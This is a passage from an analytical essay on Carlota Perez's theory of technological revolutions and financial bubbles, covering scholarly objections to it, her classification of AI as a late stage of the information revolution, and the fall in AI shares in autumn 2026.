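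Investors get little help with timing from the model. On Perez's dates, the installation periods that began in 1829, 1875 and 1908 each lasted roughly twenty years before the trouble started. An investor who relied on that average would have sold technology shares in about 1991 and missed the internet boom. The model also does not identify which companies will survive a crash.

### Three objections

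Bertrand Roehner of the University of Paris 7 wrote the most useful review of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, and one of the warmest (Roehner, 2003). He said that he "tremendously enjoyed" the book and admired Perez for following one mechanism through several periods. He suggested that she could "hugely" increase the number of revolutions by counting those within single industries, such as nylon, plastics and jet airliners. He meant this as a way to get more data, but it raises the question of whether her count of five is arbitrary.

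Perez has a good answer for nylon and jets, which changed their own industries but not the whole economy. They therefore fail her first test, and she can treat them as parts of the mass-production revolution. Her tests work less well on her own list of revolutions. The revolution of 1875 includes steel, heavy chemicals, electrical equipment, canned food and paper, and an expert in canning knew little about copper cable. If wind and solar power have too little in common to make a revolution, it isn't obvious that these industries had enough. Solar cells are also semiconductors, so they have more in common with microelectronics than her example suggests.

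Other scholars divide the same history differently, and Perez and Murray Leach compare several versions. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee count two machine ages, the economist Robert Gordon counts three industrial revolutions, and Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum counts four. Gordon puts electricity and the car into a single revolution that starts in 1870, while Perez separates them into two. Her division makes sense if the question is how finance and institutions responded, because there were separate crashes in the 1890s and in 1929. But then she cannot also use the crashes as independent evidence that there were two revolutions.

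Another objection is that five cases cannot establish a law. Roehner put this in statistical terms, arguing that a model with more than five parameters has more parameters than observations. Perez's model has well over five, including four phases, a turning point, two kinds of capital, a bubble, rising inequality and a reform of the state. He also wanted more real data, since most of the book's six tables are qualitative. There are fewer than five complete cases because the fifth surge is unfinished, and when Perez lists golden ages she usually names only three: the Victorian boom, the Belle Époque and the post-war boom.

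Perez doesn't claim to have found a law. In a passage that Roehner quotes, she calls her results "tentative" and explains that she would notice something in one surge and then look for it at the same stage of the others. In the 2004 chapter she calls the model a "heuristic tool", not "a straitjacket to be forced upon history". These are fair replies, although she was checking the pattern against the same few histories that had suggested it. Some of her admirers claim more. The economist Brian Arthur wrote in his endorsement that economies react to technological revolutions "in predictable phases".

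Carlota Perez says a surge lasts about 50 to 60 years, but the starting dates she gives for the five surges are not very regular. They are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart, an average of 50, and only one of the four gaps falls within her range. Surges can overlap, so a gap is not quite the same as a surge's length, but these figures don't support precise forecasts.

The hardest objection for Perez to answer is that the golden age expected after the crash of 2000 has not come. Roehner, writing in January 2003, thought that on her model the world was already in the synergy phase. In *Great Surges of Development and Alternative Forms of Globalization* (2007), Perez put the world at the midpoint of the surge and said reform was due. After a larger crash a year later, she reinterpreted the crash of 2000 as half of a double bubble. In 2016 and again in 2025, she still described the present as a turning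 point. The microprocessor appeared 55 years ago, so on her usual timetable the surge should be nearly over.

Perez gives two main reasons why the golden age has not arrived. The first is that golden ages were never automatic, because each one needed governments to act. This makes her model hard to disprove, since a golden age would confirm it and the lack of one can be blamed on politicians. The second is that, as she told Lebdioui, the authorities rescued finance with "free money" after both crashes instead of reforming it, so speculation continued. This is a good reason, since the 2008 rescue was far quicker and larger than anything governments did in 1929, and it probably did weaken the pressure for reform. Gordon has a simpler explanation, which is that information technology is a lesser revolution than electricity and the car, and most of its gains have already arrived. Perez rejects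 this, but the missing golden age fits his account at least as well as hers. She admits that this surge "has lasted much longer" than the others and makes the delay one of the questions for the new book.

Her most general reply is in the paper on counting revolutions. Perez and Murray Leach write that it is "not actually possible to judge" whether such frameworks are correct, because they are theories and each divides history to suit its own question. They had hoped to compare the data behind the different schemes but found it too scant and contentious. They thus concede that they chose the number five rather than discovered it. This also weakens their complaint that people accept the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with almost no empirical grounding, since they say much the same of the whole field. They can claim only that their own scheme is more useful, which they do on the grounds that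 it shows governments when they can shape a technology.

The concession goes further than it needs to. A theory can be wrong, and several parts of this one can be checked without settling how many revolutions there have been. Economic historians can find out whether speculation paid for the new infrastructure each time, whether inequality rose before the crashes and fell afterwards, and whether state action came before each golden age or only accompanied it. Perez has made the last of these harder to test with ordinary statistics, because around 2002 she gave up the long-wave claim that GDP rises and falls with each revolution. She now defines a golden age partly by how widely people share the gains, so the evidence has to include wages, housing, health and working hours as well as output.

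## How she came to comment on AI, and what she says

Perez had been explaining for years why the dot-com crash had not led to a golden age, and when investors turned to AI, she fitted it into the same explanation. She sees AI as a late part of the information revolution that began with the microprocessor. Many people who cite her on an "AI bubble" treat AI as a new revolution in its early years, a view she has argued against since 2017.

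### From Web 2.0 to AI

In October 2007 Brad Stone of The New York Times emailed Perez to ask about the prices of "Web 2.0" companies, the social networks and similar sites that were then attracting investors. Nicholas Carr quoted her replies at length on his blog, Rough Type. Perez called the stock-market speculation an echo of the previous bubble, but she thought the expensive takeovers had a separate cause. After a technology bubble bursts, she said, the stronger companies usually buy the weaker ones cheaply until a few firms dominate each market. In 2007 there was still so much money available that the stronger companies were bidding as if at Sotheby's. Nobody knew what a small company was worth, but a large one would pay any price for it if owning it might decide who won a trillion-dollar industry.

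One of Carr's readers objected that the buyers were paying with their own inflated shares, so the takeovers cost them less than they seemed to. That is a fair point, but Perez was more worried that the speculative habits of the 1990s had continued after the crash of 2000. She could not explain why, and she warned that if finance stayed in charge, the golden age "may never arrive". Lehman Brothers collapsed eleven months later, in a credit crisis she had not predicted.

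Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2009), a former IBM executive who has kept in touch with her since 2005, quotes her as blaming the size of the credit bubble on the lack of regulation after 2000. She thought there was finally enough political pressure for reform. By her own later account there wasn't, and she was still waiting for reform when AI arrived.

She first wrote about AI at length in a nine-part reply to *The Second Machine Age* (2014), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. The reply came out between February 2016 and December 2018 on *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, a website that carries the name of her sponsor, Anthemis. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that machines had replaced muscle power for two centuries and were now starting to replace brain power. They compared computing to the old story in which the grains of rice double on each square of a chessboard and the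 numbers become enormous only on the second half of the board.

In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, Perez (2017) accepted Brynjolfsson and McAfee's distinction between machines that do the work of muscle and machines that do the work of the brain. She also allowed that the information revolution might be the first of a new set of revolutions. But she thought they had dated its start too late, by treating robotics and AI as a beginning when they were an advanced stage of a revolution that began in the 1970s. The Second Machine Age looked to her like a turning point, when the technology is in place but society has yet to decide how to use it.

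Perez still mentioned AI only as one of several technologies. In a tweet of March 2019, which Ben Thompson reproduces in his newsletter Stratechery, she compared the present to the 1930s and said that the power of AI, the Internet of Things, 3D, robots and blockchain was "there to be shaped". In May 2020 she spoke on blockchain and AI at Consensus, an online cryptocurrency event. According to the list of *Videos of Lectures and Panels* on her website, she wanted to clear up a confusion, because people often associated cryptocurrencies with her theory. She has since had to clear up a similar confusion about AI.

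### The argument of 2024

After ChatGPT made AI the main subject of technology news, Wladawsky-Berger asked Perez whether AI was the start of a sixth revolution. She replied that it continued the computer and internet revolution, and in March 2024 she sent him an article that explained why. Her fullest statement on the subject is *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024), published by Project Syndicate. Her central claim is that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution".

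Perez thinks AI will almost certainly create some industries and destroy others, as a revolutionary technology can. But in her view a technological revolution is a set of connected innovations, which no single technology can produce. AI runs on the internet, which runs on powerful chips, and all three mechanise mental work. She therefore says the information revolution made one leap with the microprocessor and another with the internet in the 1990s, and that AI may be a third.

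She supports this with older examples. In the 1930s plastics, nylon and synthetic rubber spread into every industry from textiles to construction. They made packaging cheap, encouraged people to throw things away and ruined several countries that exported natural materials. But they belonged to the mass-production revolution already under way. Electricity freed factories from steam engines and let cities grow. But generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel, so she counts electrical engineering as part of the revolution in steel and heavy engineering.

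Her other examples support her argument less well. Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, in the middle of the railway age, and made trains faster and ships stronger. About a decade later it was at the centre of the next revolution, which an observer in 1865 could not have predicted from the steel alone. Computers were in use in the 1950s and 1960s, during the age of mass production, before the microprocessor made them the basis of the information age. Perez acknowledges that a new technology can either blend into the current revolution or prepare the next one, and that AI might help to bring about a sixth, together with biotechnology and new materials. Her disagreement with people who call AI the sixth revolution is therefore narrower than it first appears, since she accepts that AI may be an early ingredient of that revolution but does not think it has started.

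### Why the classification matters

Perez says the question matters because governments should behave differently at different stages of a revolution. In the early decades nobody knows which uses of a technology will work, so the state should mostly leave financiers to pay for experiments, although she told Lebdioui that it should also protect people who lose their jobs. At a turning point the experiments have gone on long enough, and governments should intervene.

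An AI company that wanted light regulation could therefore use her theory to argue for it by calling AI a new revolution. If she is right that AI belongs to a revolution more than fifty years old, the same theory supports much more intervention. The journalist John Battelle presented this choice in the title of a May 2025 post on Battelle Media, *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* A "big bang" is her term for the event that sets off a revolution.

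In 2017 she gave another reason for preferring her classification, which is that it gives governments more precedents to study. If this is a turning point, they can look at the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s, whereas if a second machine age is starting now, the only comparable period is the beginning of the industrial revolution in England, and there is little to learn from one case. This is a reason to hope she is right, but it isn't evidence that she is.

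The choice may also be less strict than she makes it. Finance and the internet platforms could be overdue for reform while AI is still new enough to need experiment. A government could then regulate the first two firmly and new uses of AI more lightly, without deciding how many revolutions there have been.

### What she says about a crash

Her best-known remark on an AI crash comes from John Thornhill's Financial Times column of August 2025, *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*, which The Irish Times also ran. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she told him. She added that the end of the AI bubble could be "a trigger for gigantic instability", because investors in capital markets were chasing speculative games such as crypto and global debt was more than three times GDP.

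She gave no date and no estimate of how far shares might fall. She worried mostly about debt and finance, and saw AI as a possible trigger for a crisis. Two months later she told Lebdioui that a financial crisis was "in the making", and did not mention AI in that answer. Her sentence about golden ages means that good times have always come after a crash. This does not imply that a crash brings good times, and she has already waited through two crashes for a golden age.

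Other parts of the column are Thornhill's own. He cited an MIT report in which 95 per cent of the companies surveyed had no return from generative AI, and he wrote that AI was still in a "manic installation phase". That phrase seems to contradict Perez's view that the world is at a turning point, but she uses the terms loosely herself. In the interview with Lebdioui she spoke of "this long installation period" and also called the present moment the turning point. She probably means that finance should have given up control by now and hasn't, so the habits of installation have lasted into the next stage.

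She has offered several reasons for the delay. In 2017 she told a round table that people live longer, so the older generation has been slower to hand over power to people who grew up with computers. In a 2022 post, summarised on the *Articles and Blogs* page of her website, she gives six reasons, and she thinks the most important are the rise of China and a global financial system cut off from production. Each reason is plausible, but a theory that needs so many special reasons for its latest case is not much use for predicting when the AI boom will end.

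Commentators often apply her model without her classification. In a March 2026 article quoted on her website's *On the Web* page, Jacob Weisberg summarised her as arguing that bubbles often accompany the early stages of general-purpose technologies. This is a reasonable summary of her 2002 book, but applied to AI it suggests a technology near its beginning, while Perez puts AI in the middle of a revolution or later.

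### Jobs, inequality and power

Perez expects AI to destroy jobs and create others, as earlier technologies did, but gives no numbers. In 2017 she argued that the most productive new industries employ few people, but the wealth they create is spent on less productive services that suit a new way of life, and these services provide the replacement jobs. Her example is post-war America, where she says total employment grew fivefold while manufacturing employment grew by less than 30 per cent. The fivefold figure is far too high. Official figures show that payroll employment, excluding farms, rose from about 40 million in 1945 to about 71 million in 1970. She is right about manufacturing, and most of the new jobs were in other sectors.

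This example is harder to apply to AI. Factory machines could not teach a class or keep a company's accounts, so workers who left manufacturing could take jobs like these. AI can already do much of the office work they moved into, and Perez agrees that the present revolution replaces brain power. She would presumably point to the new kinds of demand that she wants governments to encourage, such as the repair and rental of durable appliances. That would create work, but she has not shown that it would create enough.

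She links inequality to populism, and told Lebdioui that populists' main supporters are "not the poor but the impoverished", people who had a secure future and lost it. In the 1930s some such people turned to Hitler, while in the United States Roosevelt won their support and improved their lives. She regards populism and the growth of giant companies as typical of a turning point, so on her account the power of today's technology firms is to be expected at this stage, but she does not think governments should accept it. Thornhill reports her view that civil society has to shape a revolution to its own ends, and gives the antitrust agencies and welfare states of earlier periods as examples.

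Perez told Lebdioui that the information revolution is spreading without direction, with an almost "juvenile" focus on games, space travel and social media, and lately on military technology. In the 2024 article she proposed subsidies for greener investment and regulation of platforms that do known harm. Above all, she wanted to reform capital markets to push money back into production. Little of this is specific to AI. She does not discuss, for instance, who should control the most capable models or how governments should test them. If AI is one part of a larger revolution, it makes sense to reform the larger system first, but officials writing rules for AI will find little detail in her work.

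In 2025 Perez appeared on a podcast with Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who also thinks societies can choose the direction of technology. *Steering the AI revolution*, a summary of the episode by the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists topics including how institutions steer innovation, how management affects inequality, and whether the way companies organise work is a public concern. It does not attribute a position on these to either guest. Perez's website lists the episode as "Steering the technological revolution", which fits her view of AI better than the original title.

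Her public comments on AI seem to stop at the end of 2025. The last lecture listed on her website is a talk on shaping technological revolutions in turbulent times, which she gave on 9 December 2025 to the Luohan Academy, a research institute founded by Alibaba. She has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

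### Does AI pass her own tests?

Perez has applied her three tests, on productivity, skills and infrastructure, to green technology, but she has not published the same analysis of AI.

The evidence that AI is raising productivity is still weak. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had risen 2.1 per cent over the previous year, a respectable increase but not a dramatic one. Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, reports Frey's view that new technology, including AI, does not necessarily raise productivity. But the test is whether a technology has the capacity to raise it, and that can take decades to show. American productivity did not pick up clearly until the mid-1990s, more than twenty years after the microprocessor, so it is too early to conclude that AI fails this test.

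AI easily passes the test on skills, since someone who understands chips or software has a good start in AI. Perez takes this as a sign that AI belongs with chips and software. But the test was designed to distinguish revolutions from unconnected sets of technologies. Neither it nor the other two tests can show where one revolution ends and the next begins.

The infrastructure test is the most interesting. Thornhill wrote that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone would spend $750 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026. Perez could reply that a data centre is more like a factory than a railway, and that AI reaches its customers over the existing internet. But she counts the electricity network as part of the infrastructure of mass production, and data centres supply computing much as power stations supply current. Her second and third revolutions also both relied on railways and the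 telegraph, so a new revolution doesn't need an entirely new kind of infrastructure.

The best case for a sixth revolution starts from her own method. Someone repeating the search that led her to microelectronics in the 1970s would probably pick machine reasoning today. It has started to produce new knowledge, while earlier computers only stored, sent or calculated with existing knowledge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation open since the late 1970s. If AI can do original research in many fields, it could change how every other technology develops. The timing fits too, since the revolutions she identifies have started about fifty years apart and the last one started in 1971.

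The best argument for her view rests on who is building AI. In her theory, a new revolution comes from outsiders, because successful companies are attached to what they already do. She calls such companies "dinosaurs" and recalls that railway magnates thought cars impractical. But the leading companies of the internet age are among the biggest spenders on AI, and they run it on the same kinds of chips and sell it over the same networks as before. OpenAI and Anthropic are outsiders of a sort, but they rely heavily on the established companies for money and computing power. The historian and novelist Ada Palmer reaches a similar conclusion by comparing computers with the printing press. Raven, in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, quotes Palmer as saying that the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI are all stages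 of one change.

Perez had the stronger argument about the technology of 2024. A chatbot that drafts letters is a very good use of computers, and "third leap" describes it well. AI that does research is harder to describe that way. If it starts to produce a stream of new materials, medicines and machines, historians may well date the sixth revolution from about now, by her own account of steel and early computers.

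### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Fifteen months after she spoke to Thornhill, AI shares fell sharply. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, the main American index of technology shares, dropped 5.5 per cent, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Chip shares fell further, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) reports a record one-day fall in points on Taiwan's stock exchange and links it to doubts about American policy on data centres after the midterm elections.

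This is not yet a crash of the kind Perez describes. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and in her view even that did not end the power of finance. Shares can also fall by 12 per cent and recover within months. A real crash would not prove her right either, because she gave no date and many people with different theories also expected one. Her model also fits an AI crash less well than her admirers suppose, because in the 2002 book each surge has one great bubble. She has already had to combine two bubbles for the information age, and AI would make a third.

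Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies gives a better estimate of the odds of a crash than Perez's handful of surges. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on that study. About 200 of the technologies had a boom that required physical construction, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. This check is not wholly independent of Perez, because Warren and Gildea write for Exponential View, whose founder, Azeem Azhar, says he draws heavily on her work. They also count single technologies, while she counts whole revolutions. Their figures still support her general warning, but they also show that a crash is not inevitable, since one boom in four did not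 end in a bust.

Warren and Gildea find that AI resembles the past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and much of the money for construction is borrowed. But builders in the earlier busts got ahead of demand, whereas by their estimate AI infrastructure currently earns 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year, or about 2.7 times in all. That would be hard to achieve, but companies can still cancel undelivered chip orders.

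If AI revenue does grow that fast, investors may avoid a bust, but Perez might not welcome that outcome. She told Lebdioui that capitalism changes significantly only when it faces a major crisis, so without a bust governments would have less reason to make the reforms she has been waiting for since 2000.
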